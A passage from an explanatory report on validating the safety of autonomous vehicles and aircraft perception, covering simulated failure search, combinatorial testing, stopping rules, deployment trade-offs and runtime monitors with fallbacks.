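After 333 rounds, the detector had failed in 571 of 999 tests, or 57 per cent, but its estimated probability of failure in real use was 0.58 per cent. Moss and colleagues calculated this estimate by using the surrogate to predict the outcome at 250,000 grid points and weighting each point by how likely it was to occur in real use. At that rate, random testing would have produced about 6 failures in 999 tests. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probability.

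The search that finds the most failures may not give the best estimate of the probability of failure. In one comparison with 90 tests, testing only in predicted failure regions produced failures in 71 per cent of tests, but the estimated probability was wrong by 22 per cent. Using all three kinds of test produced failures in only 30 per cent of tests, but reduced the error to about 4 per cent. Testing only near the boundary gave an error of 94 per cent, because the search could stay in one failure region and miss another.

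The 0.58 per cent applies to a single image, but an aircraft takes many images during a landing. As with the pedestrian detector, the chance of missing the runway throughout an approach depends on whether the misses are correlated. Moss and colleagues, whose work was funded by the aviation company Xwing, reported that the method was supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

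### A commercial truck planner

Researchers had tested most of these search methods on simple driving software, which fails often. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues tried two of them on a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the study, and three Torc employees were co-authors. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway while sensor noise gives the truck the wrong position for the car.

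They did not measure the noise of a real sensor. They wrote a noise model to serve as a requirement, with random errors that average zero and grow with distance. With distances in metres, the standard deviations are

σ (ahead) = 0.02 × distance ahead + 1

σ (sideways) = 0.00625 × distance sideways + 0.2.

The sensor requirement specifies a standard deviation of 2 metres for the error along the road when a car is 50 metres ahead. Warner and colleagues argue that a truck whose sensor meets this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated truck. The test results then apply to any sensor that meets the requirement, not just one product.

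One method was AST. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a diffusion model to produce sequences of sensor errors. Diffusion models are a kind of neural network often used to generate images. DiFS started with 500 random sequences, kept the 30 per cent that brought the vehicles closest together, and learned to produce more like them. After another round of 500, Warner and colleagues tested 300 new sequences.

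| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing time | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0 | 26.2 hours | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours | $0.518 |

The costs cover only the rental of a cloud computer at $1.20 an hour. Training took another 9 hours for AST and 13 hours for DiFS, which adds about $11 and $16. Even with training included, each method found collisions for less than the cost of the random runs, which found none.

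AST needed less simulation per collision, but nearly all its collisions followed one pattern, a problem called mode collapse. DiFS found fewer but more varied collisions, and the noise that caused them was much more probable. The average log-probability of the noise was −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS, a difference of about 600 powers of ten. That comparison is rough, because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted.

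DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classed four of the collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 metres per second squared. They attributed the other five to the planner. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so earlier braking might also have prevented some of the four classed as unavoidable.

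Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do. A car that cuts in one metre ahead at high speed will cause a crash whatever the software does. Counting that crash against the software is a false rejection, and repairing the planner won't prevent it.

The AST collisions were still useful for finding what to repair. Warner and colleagues extracted three typical noise patterns from them, and these patterns caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. When they moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, the trained adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs. Developers could replay such patterns after each software change to see whether the weakness remains.

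### Why 94.6 per cent is not a failure rate

The 94.6 per cent measures how well the adversary had learned to cause collisions. In a preliminary experiment with the same truck and noise model, AST caused collisions in 96 per cent of runs with one learning rate and in 3 per cent with another. The learning rate controls how fast the adversary changes its behaviour and is not a property of the truck.

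The 2,000 random runs are better evidence of how often the truck would crash under this noise model. By the rule of three, the probability of a crash is below 0.15 per cent per encounter, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3.1 per cent from DiFS is more than 20 times that limit because DiFS also learned to oversample dangerous noise.

Importance weights could in principle turn such results into a probability, but Warner and colleagues did not report a weighted estimate. It would apply only to one cut-in scenario with the worst permitted sensor. To get a rate per mile, a developer would also need to know how often trucks meet such cut-ins. If the probability were 1 in 100,000 per cut-in and a truck met one every 100 miles (both invented figures), this scenario would cause one collision per 10 million miles. Collisions in all other scenarios would add to that rate.

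### When to trust a simulated probability

Small errors in the exposure distribution can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and they note that real flight data would give a more realistic estimate. Under their assumption, a detector that fails on every approach steeper than 5 degrees and on no others would fail on about 3 approaches in 100,000. If the true standard deviation were 1 degree, it would fail on 2.3 per cent, about 700 times as many.

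The simulated sensor errors also have to last about as long as real ones. Warner and colleagues found that a leftward error was necessary for a collision, but the truck experiment treats errors as independent from one moment to the next. If a knocked sensor kept the same error throughout the encounter, the chance of ten successive errors of at least one standard deviation to the left would rise from about one in 100 million to 16 per cent. A requirement therefore needs to limit how long errors persist as well as their size, or a real truck may be less safe than the simulated one.

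The same argument assumes that a planner that copes with large errors will also cope with smaller ones. Li and colleagues tested a similar assumption about traffic situations on eight openly available autopilots. For most of them, passing a difficult test did not guarantee passing an easier one. Such inconsistency is also a problem for Bayesian safety validation, because the surrogate predicts the results of untested cases from similar tested ones.

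Someone also has to check the simulator against reality. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's output in flight with its output in simulation. This is sensible, but it leaves out the dangerous approaches, which are the main reason for using a simulator. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulated results carry over to real trucks.

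Replaying recorded drives avoids some of the difficulty because the images are real. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice for testing software changes. But a recording made with one sensor may not suit another with a different resolution or mounting position, and even the vibration of the test car can affect the measurements. The other drivers in a simple replay also can't react, so if new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording.

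### What still has to happen on the road

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce the distance developers have to drive. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. The car supplier Continental funded the review, and two of its employees took part. A supplier would save money if road tests could be shorter, which makes the negative verdict more credible.

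The table shows the methods closest to simulated search.

| Method | How it could reduce driving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Driving difficult routes and weighting the results | More failures per kilometre | Nobody has worked out suitable weights for real routes |
| Replaying recorded drives | No new test drive for each software change | No proven way to adapt recordings to new sensors |
| Testing selected scenarios | Short tests instead of long drives | No accepted measure of how many scenarios are enough |
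| Estimating the trigger and the system's response separately | A separate, faster test for each | The estimated response may not apply to a new version |

Simulation can replace some test driving if we estimate separately how often a trigger occurs and how often the car responds to it wrongly. Suppose metal bridges can make a car brake for no reason, and road data shows with 97.5 per cent confidence that cars meet at most one such bridge per 1,000 kilometres. About 37,000 varied simulated crossings without a needless stop would show, with the same confidence, that the car brakes at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. Together, these results support a limit of one needless stop per 10 million kilometres with at least 95 per cent confidence. Road testing alone would take 30 million kilometres to support the same limit.

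The saving applies only to bridges, and only if the simulator reproduces their radar echoes well. The 30 million kilometres would also have covered tunnels, drink cans and triggers that nobody had thought of. A simulator can vary only what its developers put into it, so it can't reveal an object they didn't know to include.

The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review had similar doubts. They were most concerned with end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. The review involved 21 people at one long-established car maker. The paper does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Song and colleagues also searched 1,389 papers and selected 17 that addressed their main questions. Sixteen of these described ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one dealt with how to argue that testing is complete.

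The practitioners found most of the 17 methods relevant. They were particularly interested in one that changes the pattern on a pedestrian's clothing, because they had seen clothing colours make real systems miss people. They were less convinced by a method that alters individual pixels, since a real camera might never produce such an image. They also doubted some scenarios that reinforcement learning generated, because these broke traffic rules in ways that were hard to interpret.

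There were also practical obstacles. Many of the company's scenarios came from recorded drives that engineers could not freely change, and its software did not yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale. Some of the published methods needed several complicated programs to work together. The practitioners also wanted a common way to compare the methods, and they still had not agreed on how much of the range of possible scenarios a test should cover.

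## Which failure modes are worth testing for, and when should testing stop?

No team can test every situation a car may meet, even with a complete list of the conditions that matter. Suppose a pedestrian detector's performance depends on ten conditions, such as the sun's height, rain, the person's clothing and the car's speed, and engineers divide each into five values. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one for ten minutes on a track would take about 186 years without a break.

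The truck simulation described earlier takes 47 seconds a run. At that speed, a thousand computers could simulate every combination once in a little over five days. But with twenty conditions there are about 95 trillion combinations, and the same computers would need 142,000 years.

### Testing every pair of values

Most failures need fewer than ten conditions to coincide, so engineers often settle for a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two conditions occurs at least once. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations. Each test sets all ten conditions at once, so it covers 45 of these combinations. The smallest known set has 36 tests, which take six hours on the track. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* that no set can have fewer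 than 30.

The evidence for this shortcut comes from ordinary software. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single value triggered 67 per cent of failures in a NASA database application. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and up to three for 98. Across the systems they cite, which include medical devices and a web browser, no failure needed a combination of more than six values.

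Pairwise testing leaves out most combinations of three. The example has 15,000 of these, and 36 tests can cover at most 4,320, or 29 per cent. If the detector misses people only when the sun is low, the road is wet and their clothes are dark, the team will probably not test that combination. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise tests may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more, and consider them insufficient for critical software. Covering every combination of three would take at least 125 tests, which is still few enough to run easily in a simulator.

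A learned detector also fails less predictably than a database. A programming error usually causes a failure every time its conditions occur, so one test under those conditions is usually enough to find it. If low sun and dark clothes together make a detector miss 10 per cent of people, one test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The team would have to run each test 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, so 36 tests would become 1,044.

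The five values are a simplification, so a team that tests with the sun at 0, 15 and 30 degrees may miss a failure at 6 degrees. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which testers cover combinations of ranges and then draw exact values from each range, often according to how common those values are on real roads.

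Another way to reduce the number of tests is to run only the hardest ones. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds small test sets from pairs and triples of influential factors, and recommends grouping conditions by known rules, such as that a slippery road is never less demanding than a dry one. But that rule describes only the road, and software can still fail an easier test after passing a harder one, as mentioned earlier. Coverage measures rely on another property, that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point should also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested also lack this property. Without it, a tester cannot safely treat the situations between two successful tests as covered.

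Teams can still use coverage to find gaps. The driving simulator CARLA has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps, according to Li and colleagues, so randomly chosen routes will rarely include one. The link between a coverage percentage and safety is less clear. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines the share of single values and the share of pairs that a test set covers into one score. With equal weights, covering 80 per cent of values and 50 per cent of pairs would give 65 per cent, but a car with that score could be safe or dangerous, depending on what the tests missed. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues also left open how coverage relates to safety.

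### Three failure modes and one budget

Coverage gives a rare, deadly failure the same weight as a common, trivial one. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that safety testing has to rank failures by importance. One way is to calculate the expected harm that testing and repair would avoid for each unit of cost:

priority = (expected events × harm per event × share prevented) / cost.

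Suppose a team has 18 weeks before a fleet goes into service and knows of three failure modes. One unit of harm is a minor rear-end collision, and all the figures are invented.

| Failure mode | Expected events in service | Harm per event | Share prevented | Harm avoided | Weeks of work | Harm avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless braking at metal bridges | 200 | 1 | 90% | 180 | 6 | 30 |
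| Late detection of pedestrians at night | 2 | 200 | 60% | 240 | 12 | 20 |
| Missing an overturned lorry | 0.1 | 1,000 | 50% | 50 | 10 | 5 |

The team should spend six weeks on bridges and twelve on pedestrians, which avoids 420 units of harm. If it started with the most severe failure instead, it would spend ten weeks on lorries and the other eight on pedestrians. That plan avoids only 210 units, assuming that a partly finished job avoids a proportional part of the harm.

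The frequency of overturned lorries is the least certain number in the table. The 0.1 could be the average of a 90 per cent chance that the fleet would have 0.02 such events and a 10 per cent chance that it would have 0.82. Work on lorries would avoid 41 units a week if the higher figure is right, which would put it at the top of the list, but only 1 if the lower figure is right. An engineer who entered the more probable figure would leave out most of the expected harm, because 82 per cent of it comes from the less probable case.

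The team could search crash records to find out which figure is right. There is a 90% chance that the answer would not change the plan. If it did, the team would deal with lorries first, then bridges, and spend the last two weeks on pedestrians. That would avoid 630 units of harm, 210 more than the original plan. Since there is a 10% chance of this gain, searching would avoid an average of 21 more units. A week of work on pedestrians avoids 20, so the search is worth doing if it takes about a week or less and gives a reliable answer.

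A similar search about bridges would waste time, because the team would do all the work on bridges whether the fleet brakes needlessly 150 times or 250. Across that range, the work avoids between 22.5 and 37.5 units a week. It is easy to spend weeks refining a number like this because the data is plentiful.

The harm column requires a judgement about how many dented bumpers are as bad as a death, which more data cannot settle. Regulators have the same difficulty in their cost-benefit tests. The ranking also needs revision after each software update. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that testing against a fixed list of failure modes leads to false confidence, because developers tune the software to the list.

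### Estimating what is still unseen

The ranking includes only failure modes that somebody has thought of or seen. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a team has recorded n events and N₁ types of event have occurred exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n.

The reason is that N₁ of the n recorded events are the only ones of their type, so removing any one of them would leave no other event of that type in the records. If the order of events is random, the next event should be of a new type with a probability of about N₁/n.

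Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and records 400 surprises, events in which a car did something its engineers had not expected. The engineers sort them into types and find that 20 types occurred only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 20/400, or 5 per cent. Since the fleet has a surprise every 2,500 miles on average, it should meet a new type about every 50,000 miles.

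A developer can turn this into a stopping rule. Suppose one in a hundred surprises of a new type would injure someone, and the developer accepts one such injury per 10 million miles. New types may then appear no more than once every 100,000 miles. The estimated rate is still above that limit, so the fleet has to keep driving. After 3 million miles, 12 types have occurred once and 8 have occurred twice. The estimate is now one new type every 250,000 miles, which is within the limit.

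That estimate has a margin of error. The standard error of the count is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂), where N₂ is the number of types seen twice, so here it is √28, or 5.3. For about 95 per cent confidence, the team adds 1.64 standard errors to the 12, which gives 20.7. Dividing 3 million miles by 20.7 gives one new type every 145,000 miles, so the fleet meets the limit and testing can stop. As with the mileage tests, the team should decide beforehand when to make these checks.

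If no type has occurred only once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The team can then close its list of failure types and apply the rule of three to a final run. If it drives another 300,000 miles without seeing a new type, it can be 95 per cent confident that new types occur no more often than the limit of one per 100,000 miles.

The estimate depends heavily on how people sort events into types. If they file a mattress, a ladder and a loose horse under "unusual object", almost no type has only one event and testing seems nearly complete, but testing will never seem complete if they treat every mattress as a different type. A sensible rule is to group two events if the same repair would deal with both. The estimate also assumes that the fleet drives where customers will drive and that somebody records surprises even when they end safely.

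### When fixing failures stops helping

Finding and fixing surprises one at a time works well if a few types cause most of them. Koopman (2018), a self-driving car safety engineer, used two imaginary cars to show how this approach can fail. Each car has one dangerous surprise per million miles. Testers drive each one for a billion miles and repair everything they find. The last two rows of the table add estimates calculated from his figures, assuming every repair succeeds.

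| | Few types of surprise | Many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types found in testing | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0 | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | Over 20 billion | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about a thousand surprises during the test. The repairs make the first car almost free of them, while the second hardly improves. Halving the second car's rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of test driving. Statisticians call its distribution heavy-tailed, because rare types of surprise together make up a large share of the total.

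The Good-Turing estimate differs clearly between the two cars long before the billion miles are over. After 10 million miles, each car has had about ten surprises, nearly all of new types. After 300 million miles, the first car has had about 300 surprises, of which only about 15 are the sole example of their type, so its estimate has fallen to 5 per cent. The second car's estimate is still above 99 per cent, which gives its team good reason to stop relying on individual repairs, although the car is not yet safe.

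Koopman's example shows that a heavy tail would defeat this kind of testing, but it does not show that real roads have one. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world. His second car is also an extreme case, because each repair fixes only one type. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situations. Suppose the 100,000 types belong to 1,000 classes of equal size, and repairing one type repairs its whole class. After a billion miles, testers would have met 63 per cent of the classes, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles, a much smaller improvement than the first car's.

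A developer can also arrange help for situations the car has not learned to handle. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman favours remote assistance, in which a person advises the car from a distance. He says the industry needs to take the effectiveness of remote assistance more seriously. For this assistance to work, the car must first recognise that it needs help.

### What waiting costs

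Longer testing may also lead to more deaths if automated cars would be safer than the people who drive in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND compared allowing automated cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

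The case for deploying automated cars early depends on whether doing so would delay safer ones. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would save 400 lives a year. Waiting five years for a car that is 75 per cent safer would therefore mean 2,000 more deaths, provided that the better car arrives at the same time either way. Under that assumption, starting early always saves more lives than waiting, and the difference is larger if experience on the road speeds up the improvement.

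The conclusion can reverse if an early start delays the better car. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) write that every publicised incident reduces confidence in the industry. The 75 per cent safer car would save 3,000 lives a year at the same share of traffic. If a bad crash led regulators or customers to reject automated cars for eight months after the better car was ready, the delay would cancel out the 2,000 lives saved by starting early. Nobody knows how probable such a reaction is, and it could also follow a crash by a car released later.

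A more serious difficulty is that nobody could know before release that a car was 10 per cent safer. By the formula from Kalra's earlier study with Paddock, a developer would have to test the car for about 51 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving such an improvement in the death rate. The developer would therefore have to release it on weaker evidence, and if it turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, the same fleet would cause 400 extra deaths a year instead of preventing 400. This weakens the case for a wide release when the estimated advantage is small, but less so when it is large.

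In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman disputes the broader claim that companies have a moral duty to deploy the technology because it saves lives. He objects partly that cheap automated travel may increase traffic. If cars were 10 per cent safer per mile but people travelled 15 per cent further, deaths would rise by 3.5 per cent. He also wants automated cars to meet several conditions, such as not shifting risk onto pedestrians, but once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. He and supporters of early release therefore disagree mainly about what a car must achieve first, and neither view gives much reason for a delay that brings the car no closer to meeting those conditions.

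### More testing, fewer conditions or a smaller fleet

A developer who is unsure about a car can narrow its operational design domain (ODD) instead of releasing it everywhere or keeping it on the test track. Suppose 15 per cent of a fleet's miles are at night, and those miles account for 60 per cent of the expected harm. Operating only by day would cut the harm per mile by 53 per cent. The restriction works immediately and prevents even night-time failures that nobody has discovered.

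A narrower ODD saves less testing than one might expect. Removing one of the ten conditions in the earlier example cuts the number of combinations by 80 per cent, but a pairwise test set for the other nine still needs at least 30 tests. Excluding night driving, for example, also puts people at risk if those who would have taken an automated taxi drive themselves home tired or drunk.

Staged deployment keeps the driving conditions the same but limits the number of cars. If a fleet meets a new type of surprise every 250,000 miles, and one in a hundred of these surprises injures someone, then a hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would meet about 20 new types a year and cause an injury from one of them about once every five years. Ten thousand cars with the same software would cause about 20 such injuries a year. Starting with the small fleet gives engineers time to fix the problems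 they find before deploying the larger one.

A test fleet with trained operators would find the same 20 types over the same distance, and the operators might prevent the injury. Staged deployment is therefore easier to justify when operators add little protection, or when paying passengers change the situations the car encounters, for instance by asking to stop in awkward places. For a failure mode that engineers already know and can reproduce in simulation, further testing is usually better because it puts nobody at risk.

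If the problems are heavy-tailed, a first stage with few surprises is poor evidence for a large expansion. A hundred cars like Koopman's second one would have about five surprises a year, and fixing their causes would do almost nothing to prevent the next five. Ten thousand cars would have about 500 a year, nearly all new. Before each expansion, the developer should check how many recent surprises there were and what share of them were new. If that share is not falling, a larger fleet will mostly produce more surprises, and narrowing the ODD is the safer choice.

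## Can a system be made good enough by detecting its own uncertainty?

A program that screens retinal photographs can refer doubtful ones to a specialist. Its mistakes then reach patients only in the cases it decides without a referral. Similarly, a self-driving car can slow down, stop or ask a person for help when its perception seems unreliable. Engineers call the component that picks out the doubtful cases a runtime monitor, and the system's response a fallback.

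If a component makes errors at a rate e, and the monitor misses a share m of them, then

undetected error rate = e × m.

If a car's detector misreads 1 scene in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those errors, the monitor misses an error in 1 scene in 10,000. Reaching that rate by improving the detector alone could take far longer than adding the monitor.

The price is that the monitor also raises alarms when the detector is right. If it does so for a share f of correct outputs, then

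fallback rate = e × (1 − m) + (1 − e) × f.

Because errors are rare, the second term is usually much larger than the first.

### Errors caught and needless fallbacks

Most monitors calculate a score for each output and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The table shows the trade-off for a million scenes, 1,000 of which the detector misreads. It assumes that the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are three standard deviations apart.

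| Share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm | Needless fallbacks | Undetected errors | Extra needless fallbacks per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 536 | 2 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 250 | 31 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 88 | 250 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 43 | 1,100 |

Catching the last few errors causes far more needless fallbacks than catching the first few hundred. As with the threshold for braking, the best row depends on how much more harm an undetected error does than a needless fallback. If an undetected error does 100 times as much harm, the team should choose the second row. A screening program can use a lower threshold than a car, because an unnecessary referral does less harm than an unnecessary stop in traffic. A better monitor improves every row. With the centres four standard deviations apart, a 1 per cent alarm rate would leave 47 undetected errors instead of 250.

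*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tests a monitor called FAME on a neural network for perception. In 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so the true false alarm rate is at most 3.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The results are good, but the samples are small. A monitor that misses a fifth of all failures could still catch 29 out of 31 by luck, and a false alarm rate of 3.6 per cent would cause a needless fallback in about one scenario in 28.

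### Calibrated confidence

The simplest monitor uses the confidence that a neural network outputs with each answer. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 90 per cent of the boxes to which a pedestrian detector assigns 90 per cent confidence should contain a pedestrian. If only 70 per cent do, the network is overconfident. Engineers check calibration by counting correct answers on labelled images.

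A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score z by a constant T, which engineers choose using a separate set of labelled images. For a yes-or-no answer,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A raw score of 4.6 gives 99 per cent confidence when T is 1, but 91 per cent when T is 2.

Calibrating the confidence scores lets engineers compare them with a threshold for braking. It doesn't help the monitor separate right answers from wrong ones, because the scores stay in the same order, so the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms is unchanged. A program can even be calibrated but useless. If 2 per cent of eyes are diseased and the program reports a 2 per cent probability of disease for every photograph, its probabilities are calibrated but don't show which patients to refer.

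Like a failure rate, calibration depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the answers a system gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 98 per cent of the time in dry weather and 50 per cent of the time in rain. If one in six of these answers is given in rain, 90 per cent are right overall, so they are calibrated. If half are given in rain, only 74 per cent are right.

### Conformal prediction

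Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers, and guarantees how often it will contain the truth. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead. Engineers take n situations that they did not use for training, measure the true distances and sort the camera's errors by size. If α is the share of misses they will accept, they select the error with rank

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

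With 999 situations and a permitted miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 3 metres, the car turns every new estimate into a range that extends 3 metres either side of it. The range will contain the true distance at least 99 per cent of the time.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 99 per cent chance of being one of the smallest 990. This holds however the camera's software works, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. When the output is a label, the method produces a set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and a large set can trigger a fallback.

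The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new situations together would not change their probabilities. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of the 999 situations were at night, the ranges could contain the truth every time by day and 90 per cent of the time at night. Customers who do half their driving at night would get 95 per cent coverage, with five times as many misses as the engineers intended. Engineers can calibrate separately for night driving, but they need enough night data and have to know in advance that darkness matters.

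Successive video frames also break the assumption because their errors are correlated. The method still needs large amounts of data on rare failures. A guarantee of at most one miss in a million requires at least 999,999 situations. With fewer, k is larger than n and the only range that satisfies the guarantee is infinitely wide.

### Inputs unlike the training data

If a network has learned only upright lorries, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it has classified an overturned one correctly. Many networks divide all their confidence among the classes they have learned, so one might label the overturned lorry a bridge with 95 per cent confidence. A detector of unfamiliar inputs instead measures how much an image differs from the training images, often by comparing the network's internal features. Another method is to train several networks and raise an alarm when their predictions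 differ, since the predictions are more likely to match on familiar images than on strange ones.

Most alarms from such a detector can be false, as with alarms for rare dangers on the road. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector flags 1 per cent of familiar ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every correct one, even if it catches every unfamiliar image. Some of the correct alarms are also unnecessary, because the network may still recognise an unfamiliar object, such as a van with strange paintwork.

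More seriously, a system can make a dangerous error on an input that looks familiar. If low sun hides a stopped vehicle from an automated car, the image may resemble many training images of an empty road. Williams's proposed statistical model could help if the car used it while driving. The model would use the car's estimates of the fog, the light and the state of its camera to predict the probability that the car would detect a hypothetical vehicle at a given place. If that probability is low, an image showing no vehicle is poor evidence that the road is empty, and the car should slow down.

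A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs needs other checks alongside it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines an anomaly monitor with a function monitor, which are meant to keep an automated vehicle operating when its learned perception fails.

### Checking for contradictions

A system can also compare its sensors. If the radar reports an object where the camera reports none, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Adding a third sensor costs more but can often identify the error, unless heavy rain affects all three.

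A single sensor's reports can also contradict each other over time. In one of the FAME tests, the network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames during sun glare. The monitor had been tracking her and raised an alarm because she disappeared from the network's detections while close to the car, without leaving the area it was checking. It could not have raised this alarm for someone the network had never detected.

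Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, went further and tried to identify the cause of a fault without a second sensor. They simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with one camera. Its software runs six tests on the images, such as counting recognisable landmarks and measuring sharpness. For each of three possible faults (a fast-moving view, a damaged lens or poor visibility), it predicts what the tests would show if that fault were present, given the spacecraft's position and motion. These what-if predictions are the "counterfactuals". The software compares them with the actual results and updates the weight of each fault by Bayes' rule:

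new weight of fault i = (old weight of i × probability of the results under i) / (the sum of these products over all faults).

Suppose the camera finds few landmarks, and a damaged lens and a dark surface are equally likely explanations. The spacecraft turns towards a brighter area, but the camera still finds few landmarks. If that would happen 90 per cent of the time with a damaged lens and 10 per cent of the time with a dark surface, the probability of a damaged lens rises from 50 to 90 per cent. An active version of the method chooses the turns that best distinguish between the possible faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

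Every method in the comparison, including one with fixed thresholds, identified the severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active version identified the mild faults. Han and colleagues also found that the test results vary with the view and the spacecraft's motion even when the fault is the same, so a fixed threshold can give false alarms when the scene changes.

The experiment simulated three faults, all of which were on the software's list. In real use, some faults will not be on the list. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time. A car has less freedom than a spacecraft to turn just to diagnose a fault, although it can slow down to gain time for more measurements.

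### The monitor's own failures

A monitor can miss an error, raise a false alarm or stop working without anyone noticing. It can also raise an alert too late, as happened in the Tempe car. It therefore needs its own failure analysis and requirements, including a time limit for raising an alert.

The formula e × m is valid only if m is the share of the component's real-use errors that the monitor misses. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1 scene in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of the artificial errors that testers insert into the detector's output. The testers would expect 1 undetected error in 100,000 scenes. But suppose 30 per cent of the real errors happen in glare, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, misses half of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It then misses 15.7 per cent of all errors, and 1 scene in about 6,400 contains an undetected error, about 16 times as many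 as expected. Shared training data or a shared computer can have the same effect.

Adding a monitor doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. By the rule of three, a monitor must catch all of about 300 detector errors to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. A detector that is wrong once in 1,000 scenes takes about 300,000 scenes to make that many errors. Showing directly that the detector and monitor together make fewer than 1 undetected error in 100,000 scenes also takes about 300,000 scenes. Developers save time only if they can collect errors faster, for instance by searching for them in simulation, and those errors resemble the ones that occur on the road.

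Testers also have to check that an alarm leaves enough time to act. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes 85 simulated scenarios that ended in a collision although a monitor had raised an alarm. When the researchers reran them with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the system avoided 82 of the collisions. They had not yet tried the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing. They also repeated their tests under eleven changed conditions, including delayed, noisy and missing sensor data. They kept the alarm thresholds fixed, which is realistic because nobody can retune a monitor each time a customer's car meets a new disturbance.

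Monitors can differ widely in how often they trigger a fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares several in a benchmark with random traffic and faults. One that judged only the current state of the car's mission triggered 30.3 fallbacks on average, while one that predicted driving risks triggered 2.8. The two monitors detect different problems, so the counts don't establish which is better. The paper also notes that a car can drive safely and still fail its mission by reaching a required checkpoint late or skipping it.

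### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog.

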